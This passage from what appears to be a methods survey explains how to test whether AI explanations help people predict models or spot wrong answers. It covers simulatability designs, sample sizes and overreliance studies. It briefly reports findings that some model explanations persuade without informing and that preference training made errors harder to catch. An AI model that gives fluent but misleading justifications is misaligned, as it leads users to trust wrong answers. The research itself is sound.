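Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two versions of this test. In *forward simulation*, participants predict the model's output for an input they haven't seen. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for a changed version of that input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both versions with 32 students, and later studies have borrowed much of their procedure.

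Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot, "Can I return opened headphones?" It answers "no" and explains that customers can't return opened products that touch the skin. A participant who believes this will expect the chatbot to answer "no" to "Can I return an opened razor?" as well. If it answers "yes", the explanation has misled the participant about the chatbot, even if it describes the shop's policy correctly.

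### The procedure

1. Choose the test inputs and record the subject model's outputs. Include many inputs on which the model is wrong.
2. Tell participants to predict the model's output and not to give the right answer, and check that they have understood this.
3. Have them predict without explanations.
4. Have them predict with explanations, keeping all other information the same.
5. Compare the two accuracies, using a separate control group or a counterbalanced order to rule out the effect of practice.

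The errors in step 1 matter because, as with simulated readers, people who can solve the task themselves would otherwise score well without knowing anything about the model. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions for each class. In their counterfactual test, half of the changed inputs kept the original output, so a participant who always repeated that output would score 50%.

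A sample split evenly between the chatbot's correct answers and its errors gives a different score from ordinary use. Participants who predict 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the errors score 60% on the balanced sample, but they would score 84% in a shop where the chatbot is right 90% of the time. Reporting the results for correct answers and errors separately lets readers work out either score.

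The instruction in step 2 goes against habit, since most people try to answer questions correctly. *VisionLogic* (2025), a study of image classifiers, tells participants to focus on the AI's behaviour and not on what they think is correct. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, call the subject model a "robot" and ask participants to guess its answer even if they think the robot is wrong. They also ask for a short written reason, which helps to catch misunderstandings. For example, a participant who writes "I think the correct answer is yes" has probably given their own answer instead of predicting the robot's.

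Participants should also have to make a prediction for every input. If they can skip inputs they are unsure about, an explanation that applies to only three of fifty could score 100%. Hase and Bansal required a prediction each time for this reason, and Hong and Roth let participants express doubt through a separate confidence rating.

### Keeping the output out of the explanation

An explanation often contains the output it explains. If participants read "no, because customers can't return products that touch the skin" and then have to predict the chatbot's answer to the same question, they only need to copy the "no". LIME's explanations have the same problem because they include the predicted probability. Hase and Bansal point to three earlier studies that used the same inputs for explanations and test questions.

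In a forward test, researchers can avoid this by explaining one set of inputs and testing participants on another. Hase and Bansal's participants studied 16 explained examples, then predicted the model's output on new ones without looking back. Some found it hard to remember what they had learned, so a low score may reflect poor memory as well as a poor explanation. In a counterfactual test, participants can keep the explanation in front of them, because it concerns the original input and they are predicting the model's output on a changed one.

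Participants can also see an explanation of the test input itself if it doesn't reveal the output. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed people a wavy line and asked whether an AI would label it A or B. The label depended on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heat map marked that stretch but didn't show the label, so participants still had to look at the line and work out the rule.

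### Ruling out practice

Hase and Bansal's participants made each prediction twice, first without explanations and then with them. The researchers attributed any improvement to the explanations. But by the second round, participants had also studied the examples twice and had more time to think about each test input, so their scores might have risen without explanations.

A control group that goes through both rounds without explanations would measure how much accuracy improves without them. If accuracy rises from 60% to 68% in the explanation group and from 60% to 65% in the control group, the explanations account for about 3 of the 8 points. Ideally, participants shouldn't know which group they are in. The instructions in *VisionLogic* tell people who see no explanation that they are in the control group, which might make them try less hard.

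It is better to give each person different questions with and without explanations. If everyone answers the same questions twice, reversing the order for half the participants doesn't work well, because people who have read an explanation can't forget it. Half the participants see explanations for questions 1–10 but not for 11–20, and the other half see the reverse. Within each group, some people should start with questions 1–10 and others with 11–20.

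In this design, what participants learn about the chatbot from the explained questions may also help them with the unexplained ones, which would make the explanations look less useful than they are. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) has more of this carry-over because, in each of ten trials, participants predict without an explanation, predict again with one, and then see the AI's actual output. The feedback helps them learn, but from the second trial on, their "unexplained" predictions also draw on earlier explanations. Showing explanations to one group and not to another avoids this problem but requires more participants.

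Hase and Bansal found that few explanation methods clearly helped people predict a model's output. They compared five methods on film reviews and census data about income, collecting 2,166 predictions. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about ±8.8. A method that shows a similar known example raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, ±8.6. The other results were too uncertain to show an improvement, with many intervals around ±10 points.

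Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation higher predicted the model better. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Asking people whether an explanation helped them is therefore a poor substitute for testing how well they predict the model.

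### Choosing the follow-up questions

The standard counterfactual test for free-text explanations comes from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023). A language model reads an explanation and writes new questions that the explanation might help to answer. People then infer the subject model's answer to each question, or report that the explanation doesn't imply one. The questions whose answers they can infer form the set C\*.

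*Precision* is the share of these inferences that match what the model actually answers:

precision = (1/|C\*|) · Σ 1[h(x′) = M(x′)],

where the sum runs over the questions x′ in C\*, h(x′) is the answer that the person infers, M(x′) is the model's answer, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This differs from the precision of a neuron description. If a language model writes ten follow-ups to the headphones question, people can infer an answer to six, and the chatbot gives that answer to five, precision is 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

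*Generality* measures how varied the questions in C\* are:

generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs of different questions in C\*,

where α is a measure of similarity, such as the share of words that two questions have in common. An explanation that only helps with questions about headphones has low generality. One about every product that touches the skin has higher generality, because it also covers razors and earplugs.

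People disagree about what an explanation implies, so Chen and colleagues asked participants to judge whether an answer follows logically from it. Participants could use common sense to fill gaps. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies "yes" to the question of whether pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores. "Omnivores can eat meat" doesn't imply an answer to that question, so the question is excluded.

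On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4, where guessing would give about 50%. In one failure, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (about 0.02) or with its generality. To check that the test could detect bad explanations, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

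Chen and colleagues had no condition without explanations, however, so a precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. Participants might have guessed the chatbot's answer about the razor from its answer about headphones alone. The measure also leaves out questions to which the explanation implies no answer, about four in ten on StrategyQA. Hase and Bansal avoid this by requiring a prediction for every input.

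Longer outputs need a looser definition of a correct prediction, because two good summaries of the same text rarely use the same words. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) counts a reader's prediction as correct if the model's output falls within the range the reader expected. Poché and colleagues note that in that study, explanations helped more with tasks that depend on skill than with those that depend on knowledge.

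The source of the changed inputs also affects the result. If a language model writes questions to suit an explanation, they will tend to be ones on which the explanation can help. Automatic edits can produce text that nobody would write, such as Hase and Bansal's film review "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes its counterfactuals from real data instead. Chen and colleagues recommend that a model's users and developers choose the kind of input they care about. For the shop, that would mean questions customers have asked. Every explanation in a comparison should be tested on the same questions.

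### A two-point gain

Hong and Roth tested how much the choice of follow-up matters. They selected 50 StrategyQA questions that GPT-4 had answered and explained, once with a chain of thought and once with a justification after the answer. Each question had seven follow-ups. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 each wrote one, and the other four came from specific kinds of edit:

- *Changed premise.* One question asks whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace bowling pins. The follow-up asks the same about Oscars that someone has altered to the size, shape and weight of pins.
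- *Added context.* The follow-up states facts that the original question left out.
- *Substituted word.* A related word replaces the key term, as when "car" becomes "sports car".
- *Changed quantity word.* "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"

The participants were 28 volunteers, all students from bachelor's to doctoral level with good English. Most used language models often, but only two knew explainable AI in depth. In the first phase, they saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. The results cover 100 predictions per kind of follow-up in each phase, or 700 in total.

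| Follow-up | Without explanation | With explanation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Changed premise | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Added context | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Substituted word | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Changed quantity word | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |

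Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but call the improvement modest and uneven. The gain was about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, or 2 points. Even if only a fifth of the predictions had changed between right and wrong, the margin of error would be about ±3.3 points, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. The study also had no control group, so the gain could have come from seeing the same questions a second time. Hong and Roth acknowledge that the study was too small to detect small effects reliably.

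Participants' confidence rose much more clearly, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Practice might explain part of this rise too, but if the explanations caused most of it, they made people much more confident while barely improving their accuracy.

Participants' written reasons help explain the results. Some participants found a rule in the explanation and applied it correctly to the follow-up. When a follow-up was almost the same as the original question, they often predicted the same answer, and the explanation added little. Follow-ups that changed a premise were harder because the explanation usually didn't cover the new condition, and participants did worse than a coin flip on them.

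A persuasive detail in an explanation could also lead people to a wrong prediction. One participant correctly predicted GPT-4's answer to a question about dangerous jobs before seeing the explanation, which compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. After reading it, the participant inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger and switched to the wrong prediction. The comparison sounded relevant but did not determine GPT-4's answer.

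### Much larger gains for language-model judges

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two language models, using a larger set of questions. On average, explanations raised the accuracy of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by about 30 points and that of the stronger judge, GPT-4.1, by about 15.

These figures aren't comparable with the human result, because the judges could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted declining as a wrong answer. In one condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo judged chain-of-thought explanations by GPT-4 on follow-ups that GPT-4 had written. Its overall accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7%, mainly because the share of questions it answered rose from 56.6% to 91.4%. On the questions it answered, accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If it had flipped a coin instead of declining, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain of 16 points rather than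 33.

The judges were also poor stand-ins for individual participants. On the questions that both had answered, a judge's yes/no predictions matched people's about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but they asked both to judge what an explanation logically implies, which leaves less room for different strategies.

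Gains for judges don't always carry over to other behaviour or other simulators. Karvonen and colleagues studied unusual behaviour and mistakes by two Qwen models. The models' own explanations did not help any of five simulators, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. After Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped the weak simulators but misled the strong ones.

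### How many people a study needs

Suppose researchers want to compare one group that sees explanations with another that doesn't. They want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. If accuracy is p₁ without explanations and p₂ with them, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent judgments. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 61.4% to 63.4%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.469/0.0004, or about 9,200 judgments per group. For a rise to 71.4%, it gives about 350. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number, because the difference is squared.

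Twenty judgments from one person are worth less than single judgments from twenty people, because some people are better at the task than others. If m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same person, researchers have to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If each person makes 20 judgments and the correlation is 0.05, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Detecting a 2-point gain then takes 9,200 × 1.95/20, or about 900 people per group, and detecting a 10-point gain takes about 34.

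A paired design needs fewer people because comparing each person with themselves cancels out differences in general ability. If everyone answers ten questions with explanations and ten different ones without, the correlation within a person, ρ, multiplies the required number by 1 − ρ, or 0.95, instead of increasing it.

| | 2-point gain | 10-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judgments per group | 9,200 | 350 |
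| People needed in total, two separate groups | 1,800 | 68 |
| People needed in total, each sees both conditions | 870 | 33 |

The last row assumes that explanations help everyone equally and that nothing carries over between the two conditions.

If people answer the same question twice, as in Hong and Roth's study, the sample size needed depends on how often the explanation changes whether a prediction is right. If d is the gain in accuracy and s is the share of pairs in which one prediction is right and the other wrong, researchers need about 7.84 × s/d² pairs. When explanations correct 11% of predictions and make 9% wrong, s is 0.20 and d is 0.02, so researchers need about 3,900 pairs. With 700 pairs and the same s, the smallest gain a study could reliably detect is about 5 percentage points.

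The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the true value can be much higher. Baer and colleagues assigned 200 people to four groups, whose heat maps overlapped the stretch that mattered by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each person made 20 test predictions, and average accuracy was 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5%, respectively. The spread of scores implies a correlation of about 0.22 in the first group, where some people had found the pattern and others were still close to guessing, and 0.01 in the last. With a correlation of 0.22 in both groups, detecting a 10-point gain would require about 90 people per group instead of 34.

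Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people per group and expected to detect differences of 8.6 points with a one-sided test. Scores in the first group varied more than they had assumed, and the comparison between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85%, but the interval ran from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two explanations are equally good. To show that, researchers can use a *non-inferiority test*, in which they choose the largest loss they would accept and check whether the data rule it out. Baer and colleagues chose 10 points, and the test ruled out a loss that large between 70% and 55% overlap, but not between 100% and 85%.

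### Analysing people and questions together

The benefit of explanations also varies between questions. If that variation has a standard deviation of 15 points, a study with 50 questions has a margin of error of about 1.96 × 15/√50 ≈ 4 points, which can be reduced by adding questions but not by adding people. Hong and Roth's 350 follow-ups came from 50 original questions, so they contain less independent information than follow-ups to 350 separate questions would.

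One way to account for both sources of variation is a *mixed-effects* model,

log-odds that person i is right on question j = β₀ + β₁Eᵢⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼ,

where Eᵢⱼ is 1 if the person saw an explanation and 0 otherwise, uᵢ is how good the person is at the task, and vⱼ is how easy the question is. The effect of the explanation is β₁. A fuller version lets this effect vary between people and between questions, since otherwise the margin of error can come out too small. Hase and Bansal used a *bootstrap* instead. They repeatedly drew new samples of both participants and test items from their data and recalculated the gain each time. The spread of these gains gave the interval.

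Averages can hide large differences between people. In the group with fully correct heat maps, 23 of 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels, while many others scored close to chance. When asked what pattern the AI used, 9 of the 23 named a wrong one and 2 named none. These 11 may have learned to use the heat map without being able to describe the rule, so it is worth asking participants to state the rule as well as predict the labels. The statistical correction for rater error in studies of neuron descriptions does not apply here, because the study measures participants' mistakes.

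Researchers should publicly register their main measure, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis before they collect data. With seven kinds of follow-up, two kinds of explanation and several ways to exclude participants, some comparison will probably look impressive by chance. Baer and colleagues registered their hypotheses and labelled later analyses as exploratory.

### Who should take part

Participants should resemble the intended readers. An explanation for the shop's customers should be tested with ordinary shoppers, and one for its engineers with people who can read code. Hase and Bansal required participants to have taken at least one course in computer science or statistics because their explanations used probabilities. That made sense for their methods, but the results don't show how well the general public would predict the model.

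General education doesn't always help people make these predictions. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested how well people understand the reasoning that models write before answering simple maths problems. The researchers removed one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. Participants saw the later sentence and had to choose which of four earlier ones would change it if removed. Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree each answered 50 questions. They averaged 29.0% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%.

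A background in science or engineering, a higher degree, and frequent use of AI made no detectable difference to accuracy. On questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time, so a majority vote wouldn't have given reliable answers. Most participants had no special knowledge of how models work inside, so interpretability researchers might do better. Levy and colleagues also tested only two models, and accuracy was 37.8% on text from DeepSeek-R1 but 20.9% on text from Qwen3-32B.

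A low score is only informative if participants understood the task and tried. Levy and colleagues paid bonuses to the top half of participants and included three attention checks, which 80 of 84 people passed. Chen and colleagues required at least 9 correct answers out of 11 in a qualifying exam. Before assigning people to groups, Baer and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a comprehension check twice. The order matters because excluding people after they have seen a confusing explanation can remove those it confused and make the remaining group look unusually capable.

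### Participants who answer with AI

Participants in online studies can now have a language model answer for them. This is especially damaging to a simulatability study, which would then measure how well a language model uses the explanation. Suppose an explanation improves people's scores by 2 points and a language model's by 15. The measured gain would rise to about 3 points if 8% of participants let a language model answer, and to about 13 if 84% did.

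Those percentages come from *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026). In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a similar platform aimed at academic researchers. They recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting. They flagged participants who had copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, had pasted into every open question, or had admitted using AI. These made up 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, and people may be more tempted to use it for open questions than for yes/no predictions. Even so, a difference this large is a strong reason to avoid Mechanical Turk for prediction studies.

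Other estimates are lower. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that found likely AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in around 16% of 400 responses from another. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers reported seeing AI-written answers. The rate depends on where and how a study recruits, so researchers need to measure it in their own sample.

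Traditional checks catch some of these participants. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of the flagged participants passed a comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others. Current chatbots answer that question correctly, so the flagged participants had probably clicked through it themselves. Checking for unusually fast responses would not have helped, because flagged participants took at least as long as the others.

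Asking people not to use AI is easy and may work. When Xu and Malkin made this request on Prolific, they flagged none of 50 participants for AI use, compared with 4 of 50 without it. That difference could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk was less successful. They still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

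None of this would stop a capable automated agent. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent and tested it in 6,000 trials. It passed 99.8% of data-quality checks, including logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines. Xu and Malkin found no such agents among their participants in 2025, but these agents have since become widely available.

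Yes/no predictions leave little trace of AI use, because a participant can read the answer in another window and click. Researchers can look for signs of AI use by asking for a short typed reason and recording keystrokes and pasting. They should set the rule for excluding people in advance and report the results with and without the excluded participants. Testing people in person, as Hase and Bansal did, makes cheating much harder, and a small supervised group can show whether the gain in a larger online sample is believable.

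## Testing with people whether an explanation helps them spot wrong answers

A customer can predict a chatbot's answers without knowing whether to believe them. Suppose the shop does take back opened headphones, but its chatbot says it doesn't. A customer who reads the chatbot's explanation may correctly predict that it also says "no" about razors, but still believe the wrong answer and keep headphones that the shop would have refunded.

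In these tests, the reader decides whether to accept an answer. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is *overreliance*, and rejecting a right one is *underreliance*.

### Setting up the test

1. Choose questions with known answers and record what the model answers. Fix the share of wrong answers in advance.
2. Assign people at random to see either the answer alone or the answer with its explanation. Keep everything else the same, including any sources or confidence scores.
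3. If possible, ask people for their own answer before they see the model's.
4. Show the model's answer, record whether people accept it, and pay them for being right.
5. Report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers.

Many studies make the model wrong about half the time, as in simulatability tests. People may be more alert in such a test than in everyday use, where they see fewer errors, so the test may underestimate overreliance.

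Step 3 matters because people can agree with a model without relying on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the *switch fraction*, which is the share of people who switch to the model's answer out of those who first disagreed with it. Suppose a chatbot answers "no" to a question. If 60 of 100 customers already thought the answer was "no", and 20 of the other 40 switch to "no" after reading the chatbot's answer, agreement is 80% but the switch fraction is 50%. Answering first may make people more critical, so both groups must answer first.

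In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to solve visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern, and recorded their answers at three stages. Participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation. If participants had seen the answer and explanation together, researchers might have credited the explanation with the whole improvement in accuracy.

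### When accuracy rises but people spot fewer errors

Suppose the shop's chatbot answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. A test gives these results:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 85% | 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 80% |
| Gap between the two | 35 points | 15 points |
| Customers' accuracy | 78% | 80% |

Accuracy follows from the two acceptance rates:

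accuracy = pa + (1 − p)(1 − w),

where p is the share of the chatbot's answers that are right, a is the share of right answers that people accept, and w is the share of wrong answers that they accept. With explanations, this is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80.

The explanations raise customers' accuracy by two points, but over 1,000 questions customers accept 160 wrong answers instead of 100. Their accuracy rises only because they also reject fewer right answers, 40 instead of 120. A customer who accepted every answer without reading it would also be right 80% of the time. If the chatbot were right only half the time, the same acceptance rates would mean that explanations lowered customers' accuracy from 67.5% to 57.5%. At these rates, explanations raise accuracy only if the chatbot is right more than 75% of the time.

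The gap can mislead as well, because it has to shrink as people get close to accepting everything. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses *signal detection theory*, which separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong advice from a general readiness to accept it. The usual measure of that ability is

d′ = z(a) − z(w),

where z converts a share into a position on a standard normal curve. In the example it falls from 1.04 to 0.80. The explanations made customers readier to accept answers, and also somewhat worse at telling which ones were right.

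A study therefore has to report both acceptance rates with their margins of error, and how often the model was right in the test, so that readers can work out how accurate people would be with a model that has a different error rate. People's accuracy without the AI's answer is also worth reporting, since it shows whether they could have judged the questions themselves. When a question has more than two options, a person who rejects a wrong answer may still choose another wrong one, so Cohen and colleagues count *error recovery*, in which a person rejects the AI's wrong answer and picks the right one.

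### Explanations that persuade

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each. An imaginary assistant called Theta answered half of them wrongly. Adding an explanation to Theta's answer raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and of wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. People accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Accuracy works out at 44.5% without explanations and 47.7% with them, so explanations increased both accuracy and overreliance.

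Marusich and colleagues found that their 320 participants followed GPT-4o's predictions more often when they saw explanations. They also varied how persuasive the explanations were. The predictions, about students' results or people's incomes, were right roughly 70% of the time. For each task, one group of 40 people saw only the predictions, and three other groups of 40 also saw explanations that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers had registered the hypotheses that stronger persuasion would increase reliance and lower accuracy.

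Only the neutral explanations clearly made people follow the predictions more often. The increase with persuasive explanations could be due to chance, and reliance fell back with the extreme ones, whose exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off. Accuracy hardly differed between the groups. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones. This happened even though participants were told after every decision whether they had been right, which should have helped them learn when to doubt the model.

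Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose questions that participants could hardly check. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and gave each of them eight problems in maths, physics or chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the eight wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The five groups of 25 saw different material with the answer:

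| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided arguments improved their judgment. Their figures don't support so sharp a contrast. The gap widened in every group that saw more than the answer, and it was as wide with the full reasoning as with two-sided arguments. Only the one-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the margin of error for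 a difference between two groups is at least 14 points, and none of the differences in acceptance of wrong answers is reliable.

The paper's main measure, *false trust*, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation, and lowest, at 40.9%, for those who saw both sides. False trust also depends on the model's accuracy. In the shop example, customers accept 80% of wrong answers after reading an explanation, yet false trust would be only 17%, compared with 13% without explanations.

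### Error verifiability

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a single score for how well a justification helps people judge an answer. They call this property *error verifiability*. A rater first judges the answer alone, then an answer with its justification. The score is

v_bal = ¼ · Σ P(correct verdict with the justification | G, c₀),

where G is whether the model's answer is right and c₀ is whether the verdict without the justification was correct. The sum runs over the four combinations. Here is one way the 1,000 customer questions could divide up:

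| Chatbot's answer | Verdict without justification | Questions | Correct verdicts with justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 680 | 670 (98.5%) |
| Right | Rejected | 120 | 90 (75%) |
| Wrong | Rejected | 100 | 35 (35%) |
| Wrong | Accepted | 100 | 5 (5%) |

The four percentages average to a v_bal of 0.53. A rater would score 0.5 by accepting everything, by guessing at random, or by ignoring the justification and repeating the first verdict. The result is only slightly above that, which the 80% accuracy does not show.

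However, v_bal can also be high when the justification contributes nothing. A rater who makes careless slips and is right 80% of the time on each attempt, regardless of the previous attempt, would score 0.8 without reading the justification. Comparing v_bal with the score from a second attempt made without the justification would correct for this, as an explanation-free baseline does for neuron descriptions.

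Zhu and colleagues tested 19 undergraduates on answers to competition maths problems. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. Each figure is based on only 152 judgments, so the difference has a margin of error of around 9 points and doesn't show that justifications hurt. The students could evidently solve most of the problems themselves, so a justification could add little. Explanations again helped models much more than people. The accuracy of language-model judges that had to answer immediately rose from 55.0% to 84.8% with a justification.

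The rest of the study uses language-model judges, whose verdicts agreed only moderately with the students' (κ of about 0.5). On that evidence, training makes models more accurate without making their errors easier to catch. One small model's accuracy on school maths rose by 56 percentage points from its raw to its final version, but v_bal hardly changed. Training on people's preferences between answers even made some errors harder to spot. Among wrong answers that the judges had accepted when they saw no justification, the share they caught when they saw one fell from 72% to 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes all justifications more fluent, including those for wrong answers.

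### A study in which explanations did not raise overreliance

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found no such effect in fact-checking. They showed 208 people eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model had judged each claim true or false, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and the control group saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

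| | Control | Verdict explained | Certainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Participants also followed far fewer wrong verdicts than those in Kim and colleagues' study, who accepted around 80% of wrong answers.

Access to evidence may account for much of this. Everyone could open the two documents on which the model had based its verdict, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. The control group, which saw no explanations, made up for it by reading more, with 83% opening every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups. The explanations also quoted the documents, which made errors easier to notice. One participant wrote that reading them sometimes revealed "errors in the AI's logic". But every group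 had the documents, so the study can't show how much they mattered.

The task also differed, in that participants who doubted a verdict could choose more research, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants had to commit to the opposite answer. That option may matter a lot. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people who saw AI advice were much less willing to suspend judgment, even with money at stake. The control group's certainty score, which was below 50% for half the claims, was another warning missing from Theta's bare answers.

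The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. People who read an explanation of the verdict used 4.0 percentage points more of the wrong verdicts than the control group did, close to the 4.6-point rise Kim and colleagues found. With about 275 judgments of wrong verdicts per group, the margin of error is at least 8 points, so the study can't rule out the effect it appears to contradict.

Cohen and colleagues found that explanations clearly helped in one task. They gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. Explanations by ChatGPT-5 raised acceptance of right answers from 62.5% to 89.2% and error recovery from 27.5% to 47.5%. Participants' accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's 60%. On visual puzzles, the group shown explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest error recovery,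 16.2%, though the differences between groups could be due to chance.

Readers can check each step of an explanation of an LSAT answer against the argument on the page. With a puzzle about shapes in a grid, following a written explanation probably takes as much work as solving the puzzle. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research that fits this difference. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. However, the LSAT result comes from groups of 20, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

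### Showing sources

Kim and colleagues also tested links to sources, with and without explanations:

| Shown with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources alone improved both figures, unlike explanations alone. Adding an explanation to the sources brought back most of the overreliance but also raised acceptance of right answers. At these rates, adding the explanation would make people more accurate than sources alone if the assistant were right more than about 57% of the time. Leaving it out would still be better for someone who mostly wants to avoid wrong answers.

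Participants opened a link to a source about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though this may be because careful people open more links. Warren and colleagues' participants read much more of the sources, probably because the documents opened inside the task.

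All the links in Kim and colleagues' experiment were real and mostly accurate. However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) refers to research in which citations increased trust even when they provided only weak support. A link that nobody opens could therefore make a wrong answer more convincing.

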